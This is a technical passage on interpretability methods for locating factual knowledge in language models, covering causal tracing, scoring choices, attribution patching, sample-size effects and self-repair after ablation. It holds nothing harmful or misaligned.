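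Scores also differ in how many helpful components they identify. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the logit difference under token replacement identified seven combinations of head and token, while KL divergence identified three and probability identified two. The two combinations that all three scores identified involved the heads that earlier work had found to carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

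Another problem is that dividing by a small probability can inflate a score. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J used a score that includes the right answer's gain divided by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reran the experiment with token replacement and got an extremely pronounced peak. They attributed its height to the denominator, which was usually tiny.

### How the score shifts the decisive token

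For the main claim about facts, the choice of score matters most at the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at every token of their 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
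| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Changing the score from probability to logit difference removes more than half of the last token's advantage under either corruption. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens score higher than the last token. The same contrast between the scores appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

The worked example suggests why. A site that adds 4 to the logit difference raises the probability nearly five times as much as a site that adds 2 (0.48 against 0.10). Probability exaggerates the strongest effects when the answer starts out unlikely. The last subject token still matters under the logit difference, but the contrast in the 2022 heatmaps is sharp partly because they use probability.

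### Restoring several layers together

Restoring a window of layers raises the same difficulty as restoring A and B jointly, because the effect of restoring ten layers together need not equal the sum of their individual effects. To measure the gap, Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. They then compared each sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. For a window centred on layer 4, for example, they summed the effects of layers 2 to 6.

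With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the 2022 study, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for a window of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across all combinations of corruption, score and window size tested, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak in the middle of the network or none, regardless of the score or corruption.

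The softmax probably accounts for some of this, but the 20% figure also covers runs scored with the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda offer two further explanations but don't test which is right. Restoring adjacent layers together may keep corrupted information from entering through the layers in between, which restoring a single layer can't do. Or the layers may jointly carry out a step that none of them completes alone, such as greatly boosting the right answer. If the layers do cooperate, the joint effect describes how the model recalls the fact, but if the window merely blocks corruption, the extra height comes from the experiment. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using a window only when single effects are too small to see.

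### Window size and the layers at the edges

Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time by default when they traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and repeated the tracing with other window sizes. The effects grew with window size, so peak heights from studies with different windows aren't comparable. A ten-layer window also covers more than a third of GPT-J's 28 layers but only about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48.

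Changing the window size also moved the peaks of individual facts. A window of ten centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, because there are no lower layers to include, while one centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that is unrelated to where the model stores the fact. With wide windows, many facts peaked at layer 5, and this cluster moved towards layer 1 as Hase and colleagues narrowed the window. A similar cluster at the top moved from layer 24 to layer 28. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to the window being cut off at the edges. A fact that peaks near either end of the network needs a second trace with a narrower window before anyone infers its location from the peak.

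Restoring a window of layers blurs the location of an effect in the interior of the network. If one layer alone were decisive, every five-layer window containing it would restore the answer about equally well, so the curve would show five layers of similar height. This affects a test that Hase and colleagues used to pick out facts with concentrated effects. They required that no more than three layers besides the peak reach half of the peak effect, and 74 of the 652 facts passed. A fact that depended on one layer in the middle of GPT-J would tend to fail, because four layers besides the peak would be about as high.

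### Taking the maximum over tokens

For many comparisons, researchers want one number per layer instead of a grid of layers and tokens. Hase and colleagues took the largest effect at any token in each layer. This is convenient for comparing editing methods that work at different tokens, but the resulting curve no longer shows where in the prompt each effect occurred. For one fact, the value at layer 8 might come from "Tower" and the value at layer 20 from the last word of the prompt, although on the usual account the model does different work at those two positions.

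Taking the maximum over tokens also hides negative effects. If restoring a layer lowers the answer's score at one token and does nothing at another, the profile is roughly zero at that layer.

Measurement error adds an upward bias that grows with the length of the prompt. Suppose a layer has no true effect at any token and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of three measurements then averages about 0.04, and the largest of ten about 0.08. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because all the cells for a prompt share the same draws of noise, so their errors aren't independent. It still makes flat stretches of the profile look like weak storage.

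Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the last subject token, and separately with a window of ten layers. Neither change altered their conclusion about editing.

### Searching for sets of components

A window covers only adjacent layers, but the components that matter jointly may be far apart, and ranking them by their separate effects can miss good combinations. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and compared the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others, so no single correction factor would turn separate effects into joint ones.

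They then searched directly for the set of at most $S$ components with the largest joint effect. Trying every set is hopeless, since there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose ten of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium. Their method gives each component a dial $m_i$ between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it fully), and turns all the dials together by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

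where $\ell$ is the joint effect. The $\lambda_1$ term favours small sets, and the $\lambda_2$ term pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops once few enough dials remain above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues insert activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and measure the damage, which is the reverse of causal tracing despite the word "tracing" in their paper's title. Their procedure is a form of ablation, so restoring the sets it finds won't necessarily bring the answer back.

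On a test of gender bias with 44 sentences, they compared their search with two simpler methods in GPT-2 medium, with each method choosing 10% of the heads. Picking the heads with the largest separate effects scored 0.191 and took 2.8 minutes. A greedy method, which repeatedly added the head that most improved the current set, scored 0.208 but took almost six hours. Their search scored 0.203 in 1.6 minutes. Because of interactions, ranking components by their separate effects can also give worse results as more are added. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score from this ranking fell from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%.

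Yan and colleagues also ran the search on 200 CounterFact facts, corrupting the subject with noise and choosing among individual MLP neurons. The search found sets that lowered the correct answer's probability more than the top-ranked neurons did, and it took minutes, while the ranking took hours. But these sets are a poor guide to where the facts are. Even DistilGPT2, the smallest model, has 4,608 candidate neurons, and the sets are scored by how much damage they do on the same 200 facts that guided the search. A set chosen this way can fit accidents of the sample or favour neurons that disrupt the model in general. On a second gender-bias test with neurons, the search chose more from the first layer, which matters in GPT-2 whatever the task, while the ranking chose more from later layers.

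The bias score on that second test is a relative change in a ratio of probabilities, so it has no upper limit. With up to 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, the ranking reached a score of 103 and the search reached 68 million. It is more likely that one probability fell almost to zero than that the search found hundreds of thousands of times as much stored bias.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every site. Yan and colleagues count 76,800 candidate MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, so testing them all takes 76,800 restored runs for each prompt. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of patching from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each activation changes slightly.

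Let $a$ be the activation at some site, $a + \delta$ the value that patching would put in its place, and $M$ the score as a function of that activation. The exact effect $\Delta$ and its first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every site. The estimate extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line to $a + \delta$, so it is accurate only if the score changes at a steady rate between those points.

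In the worked example, the estimate is far too low when the score is probability. At a logit difference of −4, the slope of the probability is $0.018 \times 0.982$, or about 0.018 per unit. For site A the estimate is $2 \times 0.018 = 0.035$, but the true gain is 0.10. For A and B together the estimate is 0.07, but the true gain is 0.48. With the logit difference as the score, the estimate is exact here because the example assumes that the two sites contribute additively. In a real network, the path from the site to the output is also nonlinear because it passes through attention, normalisation and later MLP layers.

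Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the error comes from. Most of it is a term that depends on curvature:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. Earlier repairs had used the curvature of the patched component itself. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network from that site onwards was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's own ($r = 0.04$). Correcting an MLP neuron's estimate with its own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

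They correct the estimate by adding half of $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, computed for the whole network with one extra backward pass per component. For site A this raises the estimate from 0.035 to 0.069, closer to the true 0.10. When $\delta$ is large, a single correction can still be far off, so they also split the move into several steps and correct each one. For A and B together, one corrected step gives 0.21 and two give 0.44, compared with the true 0.48.

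They tested this on attention heads and used the log-probability of the correct next word as the score. The error below is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
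| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works well on the names task, except in Pythia-410M, where one step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On facts, the uncorrected errors are two to four times as large, and five steps remove only 6% to 23% of them. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient at points along the path, has almost the same error as five corrected steps on the three smaller models. This is puzzling because both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the network's response changes too abruptly for five or ten steps to capture, or something other than curvature contributes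 to the error on facts. The factual tests were also small, with 35 to 55 prompts per model, and Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts by putting a random token at one fixed position, which may not be in the subject.

The estimates can still be useful for shortlisting heads. On the factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the ranking of heads by attribution patching had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking (1 would be a perfect match), despite an error of 52% on the top five. But a shortlist can miss important heads. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect in the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

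To catch such cases, Zhang and Wang compute a reliability score, $|\delta^{\top} H \delta| / (2|\hat\Delta|)$, which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. The repeated-name head scored 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. On the names task in GPT-2, with a stricter threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged components kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. For facts, the corrected values are still inaccurate enough that the leading sites need exact patching before they are treated as locations.

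## Changing the wording, the fact and the model

The comparisons so far changed the corruption, the score or the window, but experimenters also choose the prompts and the model. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the location should stay the same after changes unrelated to storage, such as putting the same fact into a different sentence.

### One fact in several wordings

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing single facts. To demonstrate it, they traced two facts in GPT-2 XL under several wordings, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. The tool returns one layer for each prompt.

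| Prompt | Answer | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

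The layer where the experiment locates the Eiffel Tower fact moves across eight layers, a sixth of the network. A change in where the fact is stored can't explain all of this movement. The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and GPT-2 XL's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in the clean run the activations at "Tower" are identical for both prompts. Any lookup at that token therefore happens in the same layers. If both peaks are at the last subject token, the four-layer difference between them must come from the words after the subject or from the random noise.

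The words after the subject can matter because a repair at "Tower" only helps if later tokens have yet to read from it. If the final words of the sentence draw on the subject late in the network, a repair at a later layer will still help. On this reading, the peak depends both on when the model identifies the subject and on when the rest of the sentence uses it.

The noise could also be responsible. Tracing curves are often flat near the top, so a small random error can make a neighbouring layer the highest. Benz and colleagues don't report repeating one wording with fresh noise, which would show how much of the movement is chance.

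These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues treat them as exploratory. They saw similar patterns for other facts and rewordings, and say the results tended to converge on a region rather than a single layer. For "Elon Musk was born in", though, their trace pointed to layer 7, well outside that region.

Benz and colleagues also multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the model's output matrix, which gives a rough list of the words the model ranks highest at that stage. "Seattle" was among the top ten words by layer 3 in the first Space Needle prompt and by layer 2 in the second. They attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the effect disappeared in the third prompt, where "downtown" comes before the subject. So in the first two prompts, some of the support for the right answer probably came from the wording and not from the model's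 knowledge of the Space Needle.

### Did the model recall the fact at all?

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. Most tracing studies check only that the answer is right. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted prompts by how the model probably arrived at its answer and traced each group separately in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

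They used seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship, each with at least five wordings. To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct and had to appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. The subject needed a score above 1,000 for Wikipedia page views, as a rough sign that the model had met it often in training. The answer also had to pass three checks for shortcuts:

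- It must not repeat part of the subject's name.
- The name alone must not suggest it, which they tested with prompts such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:".
- The rest of the sentence must not suggest it, which they tested by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It".

The shortcut group used invented names, mostly from an online fantasy name generator, that matched no entry in the Wikidata database. The guess group used obscure real subjects for which an answer reached the model's top three predictions in only one wording. The last group contained ordinary Wikipedia sentences in which the next word isn't a fact. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, with 1,000 prompts in each group.

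| Group | Example | Where restoring MLP outputs helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Solomon also defended the network's choice of games to" (air) | Last token, late layers. Nothing stands out earlier |
| Guess | "Joseph Clay was originally from" (Ohio) | Last token, late layers, with a smaller rise at the last subject token in middle layers |
| Shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" (Japan) | Subject tokens in early and middle layers and the last token in late layers, all about equally |
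| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) | Last subject token, middle layers, with a clear peak |

The clear peak that Meng and colleagues reported appeared only for exact recall. That supports their account, since the pattern is strongest where the model is most likely to know the fact. The Llama 2 models gave broadly the same results, except that for guesses the middle layers at the last subject token had a slightly larger effect than the late layers at the end of the prompt.

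The results for the shortcut group show that a tracing effect at the subject is not enough to establish that the model holds a fact about that subject. Hirashima Hideyoshi doesn't exist, so GPT-2 XL can't have stored his citizenship, yet restoring activations at the tokens of such invented names still partly recovered the answer. The restored activations may carry only the information that the name sounds Japanese.

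The groups differ in other ways too. Invented names have no facts attached to them, but they are also unfamiliar strings, which alone could change how the network processes them. The results also depend on confidence. The main ones use the prompts with the highest probabilities in each group, and the last token had larger effects when Saynova and colleagues used the lowest ones instead. The checks for shortcuts flag an answer if it is among the ten most likely words without the real subject, which shows that a shortcut was available but not that the model used it. They also miss some shortcuts, because the name check only works for people. Saynova and colleagues say they can't be certain from tracing alone whether they are seeing different ways of answering or flaws in the method that depend on the data.

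### What an average over facts conceals

Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 prompts answered by exact recall with 340 answered by shortcuts and 330 by guessing, and traced them together. The average showed the familiar decisive site in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although two thirds of the prompts didn't show that pattern on their own.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose restoring the middle layers has an effect of 0.4 for exact recall and 0.1 for everything else, and restoring any other site has an effect of 0.1 for all prompts. If a third of the prompts are exact recall, the average effect in the middle layers is

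$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

which is twice the average anywhere else. A heatmap of the averages would show one clear peak, and nothing in it would reveal that most of the prompts had none. With raw probabilities the problem is worse, because facts with a high clean probability have more to recover and so count for more. Saynova and colleagues found a stronger peak at the last subject token in the mixed sample when they left out the scaling.

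Researchers audited 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier tracing work had relied on. About 510 of the answers may rest on a shortcut, most often because the sentence suggests the answer without the subject. Roughly 365 facts, some of which are also in the first group, concern subjects with a page-view score below 1,000. That leaves around 478 facts, or 40%, as candidates for exact recall. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because each fact has only one wording and the researchers couldn't check whether the model answered consistently. They don't claim that the 2022 findings came from a mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses.

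Some of the prompts are also flawed. Eight contain the word "not", such as "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", where "medicine" is counted as correct. Others give the answer away, such as a prompt about an athlete that ends in "plays the sport of ice". For 22 facts, noise on the subject made the answer more likely, and for another 37 it lowered the probability by less than 40%. In these cases, restoration has little or no lost probability to recover.

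Averages also hide how much individual facts differ. In the 2022 study, the best window for each prompt recovered far more than the best single window for all prompts. A researcher trying to locate a particular fact needs the trace for that fact and some measure of the trace's error, because the peak of the average may be a poor guide.

### Damaging a different part of the prompt

Standard tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it shows where the network depends on information about the subject, but not where it processes the rest of the question separately.

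*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared corrupting the subject of a prompt with corrupting the words that give the time. The test used 500 facts that change over time, all of which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly. For example, the president of the United States in 2023 is a different person from the president in 2025, so the model needs both the subject and the date.

When they corrupted the subject, restoring the MLP output at the last subject token had the most effect at layer 4, raising the answer's probability by 0.549 on average. When they corrupted the time words, this peak largely vanished. The main effects were then at the last token of the prompt, where restoring the attention output at layer 10 raised the probability by 0.356. The peak's location for the same fact therefore depends on which words the experimenters corrupt.

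Huang and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve something about the subject that doesn't depend on time, and that later layers adjust it to the date. As further evidence, they compared the activations at the last subject token between prompts with different dates. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) stayed at or above 0.97 through layers 4 to 8. They treat such activations as practically identical, but two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by

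$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.97)} \approx 0.245$$

or about a quarter of that length. A later layer could make use of such a difference. The comparison also says something only when the date comes before the subject. If the date comes afterwards, the activations at the subject are identical by construction, whatever the model does with dates.

They also tested which layers need the date, using a copy of the model that they had edited to give different answers for different dates. Tracing in the original model suggested that attention carries the date to the end of the prompt mainly in layers 10 to 15. In the edited model, cutting that route in layers 9 to 15 did not reduce consistency over time, but cutting it in layers 2 to 8 lowered a consistency score from 74.0 to 23.0. The layers with the strongest tracing effect were therefore not the ones the model most needed, at least after the edit.

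The length of the subject's name also affects the results. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, built 100 prompts with single-token subjects and traced them in four models. In all four, the effect increased at the first token after the subject. The researchers suggest that with a longer name the information builds up over several tokens and comes together at the last one, but a one-token name is too short for this, so part of the process happens at the next word. Results for long names may not carry over to short ones, even within one model.

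### Comparing models

The single-token test was part of a comparison of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 facts that the model completed correctly and added noise to the subject at three standard deviations. They then applied three tests at the last subject token, which gave conflicting results.

The first test used ordinary restoration, which had its largest effects in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, much as in earlier work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, the largest effects were in the early attention layers.

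The second test, severing, is the freezing test from the 2022 study. It holds the attention or MLP output of chosen layers in its corrupted state. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated, and the table shows how much of the tracing effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
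| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test the MLP layers matter most in every model, including the two where restoration had picked out attention.

In the third test, Choe and colleagues set the attention or MLP outputs of five adjacent layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured what share of the 50 likeliest tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this share substantially in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, and zeroing early MLP layers did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Choe and colleagues consider this the more reliable test for attention, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models rely mainly on early attention to recall facts.

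That conclusion is uncertain. The third test measures whether the model still produces words related to the subject, which is broader than recalling one particular fact. Blocking attention at the last subject token also stops the model from joining the parts of a name, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower", so any model might lose track of the subject. The single-token prompts partly answer this objection, because restoring early attention still had a large effect in Qwen when there was nothing to join. But an attention layer can also read the token it is working on, so restoring its clean output could bring back the subject's identity without adding any fact about it. Choe and colleagues' experiments therefore don't rule out that early attention in Qwen passes on the subject's identity and the MLP layers contribute more to turning it into an answer, which would fit all three results.

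Some models differed from others in their family. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also contributed significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, but blocking early attention caused a clear drop in the third test. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its larger R1 model. They mostly behaved like the models they came from, though one gave inconsistent results. Counting the DeepSeek versions, eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen, so their results aren't eight independent confirmations.

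Choe and colleagues looked for a feature of the architecture that would explain the difference and found none. Llama and Qwen use the same type of attention, for instance, but differ in where the effects are. The width of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads and the size of the vocabulary don't separate the two groups either. The cause may be in the training, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training because the families differ in many ways at once.

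### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Further training can move the peak even within one model family. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced the base and instruction-tuned versions of three recent models to decide which layers to edit. They ran 100 CounterFact prompts through each model with the usual noise and restored the residual stream one layer at a time. By their count, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 have 32 layers and Qwen3 has 36. The table gives the effects at the last subject token.

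| Model | Usable prompts | Peak layer (effect) | Second-highest layer (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 52 | 11 (0.340) | 12 (0.322) |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 51 | 12 (0.308) | 11 (0.298) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 62 | 4 (0.283) | 3 (0.282) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 58 | 4 (0.338) | 5 (0.334) |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 48 | 8 (0.831) | 9 (0.717) |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 41 | 14 (1.11) | 15 (1.02) |

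The effect can exceed 1 because Kwon and colleagues divide each rise in probability by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. An effect of 1.11 means that the restored runs recovered on average 111% of the probability that the noise had removed. Kwon and colleagues accept any prompt with a gap above 0.01, so a few prompts with small gaps may dominate the average. Saynova and colleagues avoid this by capping each ratio at 1.

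The effect sizes in the Qwen3 rows are thus hard to compare with the others. Kwon and colleagues write that Qwen3 has effects above 0.8 throughout layers 8 to 17 and interpret this as highly localized storage, but in their table, layers 9, 10, 11 and 17 of the tuned model fall below 0.8. Similar effects across ten layers would instead suggest distributed storage. Because they restored the residual stream, the results also don't show which MLP layer supplied the information.

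Tuning shifted Qwen3's highest effect from layer 8 to layer 14, seemingly by strengthening a second region where the effect was already high. Layer 14 had the third-highest effect in the base model, at 0.695, and rose to 1.11, while layer 8 barely changed, from 0.831 to 0.808. Some of the change may also come from the sample, because 48 of the 100 prompts were usable for the base model and 41 for the tuned one, so the two sets differ. The practical difference is still large for anyone using tracing to choose layers, because the six-layer range with the highest total effect was layers 6 to 11 in the base model and layers 12 to 17 in the tuned one.

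The peak's location is more stable in Llama. Kwon and colleagues found it at layer 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues also found it at layer 4 in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although they used different facts and restored MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. Their peak was higher, with a raw rise of 0.549 that would be at least as large after scaling, well above the 0.338 for the tuned Llama 3.1. Much of this difference probably comes from the samples, because Huang and colleagues only used facts that the model answered correctly.

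### How many facts a tracing peak needs

The two highest layers for base Llama 3.1 differ by 0.001 across 62 usable prompts, so the choice of layer 4 over layer 3 as the peak is close to random. The shift in OLMo 2's peak from layer 11 to layer 12 after tuning may equally be due to chance.

How many facts it takes to separate two layers depends on how much the difference between them varies from fact to fact. Kwon and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the figure here is an assumption. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across facts, the number needed for a 95% interval to exclude zero is about

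$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.1}{\text{difference}}\right)^2$$

This gives 96 facts for a difference of 0.02, as in the base OLMo 2 model, 384 for 0.01, and more than 38,000 for the 0.001 in Llama 3.1. Such small differences are rarely worth resolving, but a study that reports a single layer implies that it has resolved them.

Facts are only one source of error. The result also depends on the wording and on the draw of noise. If the experimenter traces $F$ facts with $W$ wordings each and $D$ draws of noise for every wording, the variance of the average effect at one site is roughly

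$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{FW} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{FWD}$$

where the three $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations due to facts, wordings and draws. Suppose all three are 0.2. With 50 facts, one wording and ten draws, the standard error is 0.041. Ten times as many draws lower it only to 0.040, while five wordings per fact lower it to 0.031 and twice as many facts to 0.029. Averaging over ten draws, the usual practice since 2022, deals with the smallest of the three terms and leaves the other two alone.

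Testing several wordings of one fact is also no substitute for testing several facts. Saynova and colleagues report 95% intervals and call a peak significant only if its interval lies entirely above every other site's. But their 1,000 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from at most 191 facts. If the intervals treat the prompts as independent, they are too narrow. In the extreme case where every wording of a fact gives the same effect, they should be $\sqrt{1000/191}$, or about 2.3, times as wide.

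Resampling the facts is one way to estimate how uncertain the location of the peak is, which an interval for the effect at a single layer doesn't measure. The experimenter draws a new set of facts at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all wordings and noise draws of a fact together, then recomputes the curve and records its highest layer. After a thousand rounds, the experimenter takes the range of layers that contains the peak in 95% of them. For base Llama 3.1 this range would almost certainly include layers 3 and 4, and perhaps layers 5 and 6, whose effects were 0.249 and 0.266. The range would reflect only the facts that passed the filters, so it would be weak evidence about obscure subjects or uncertain answers.

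Choosing the layer with the largest measured effect out of 32 also inflates that effect, because random errors that raise a layer's score make it more likely to be chosen. Lu and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the layer on one half of the facts and measuring its effect on the other half.

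## Removing components when others can take over

A model often still gives the same answer after a component is ablated, and this can happen even when the component normally contributes a lot to that answer. Ablation can therefore miss a component that supplies a fact. It looks like a more direct test than restoring activations in a corrupted run because removing the source of a fact should make the answer fail.

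### Two components, three arrangements

Suppose that components A and B both carry information about the Eiffel Tower. "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 logits in the clean run and by 0 in the corrupted run, where both components are corrupted. The table shows the lead after each experiment for three ways the model might combine A and B.

| How the model combines A and B | Remove A from the clean run | Remove A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run |
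|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows are toy cases from Heimersheim and Nanda, in which a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. Removal and restoration agree only in the third row, so researchers who use ablation to confirm a tracing result implicitly assume that the components' effects add up.

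If removing a component has no effect, we learn only that the model can do without it while everything else is intact. If restoring it has no effect, we learn only that it can't recover the answer while everything else is corrupted. Even both results together don't show that the component is irrelevant. Suppose the answer needs any two of three components. Removing one leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one supplies only one, which isn't. Every single-component test then shows no effect, although the model uses all three. Testing pairs would reveal this, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone make 10,296 pairs to test.

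Positive results can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When the prompt is corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. An experimenter who only restored activations would attribute the whole association to the neuron, while removing each component would show that the model needs both.

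### How later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the first arrangement in a model recalling facts. They gave a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance at the final token in two ways.

A layer's direct effect is the number of logits that its own output adds to the model's top answer. Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, this can be calculated by multiplying the layer's output by the model's output matrix, with the final normalization step held fixed. The total effect is how far the answer's logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers recompute. McGrath and colleagues took the replacements from 15 other prompts because the result varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

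They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

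To measure this self-repair, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. When a middle layer was ablated, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits. The loss and the later layers' response were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where the response explained 92% of the variance. At every layer beyond 13, the average recovery was incomplete. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, a layer that adds 1 logit to the right answer will appear to add only 0.3 in an ablation experiment.

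Some of the recovery came from other attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally suppress the model's top answer but did so less when an attention layer stopped promoting it. By layer 23, these MLP layers accounted for almost all of the recovery.

Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

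These results don't directly test the middle MLP layers at "Tower", the site that causal tracing identified in 2022. Only components at the final token affect the output directly. The middle layers at "Tower" affect it through attention, so they have no direct effect to compare with their total effect. Neighbouring layers may well compensate when an experimenter removes one of them, but detecting that would require removing several layers together.

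### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair extends beyond factual prompts and whole layers. They removed one attention head at a time from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on samples of up to a million tokens of general text. For each head they computed

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

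where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

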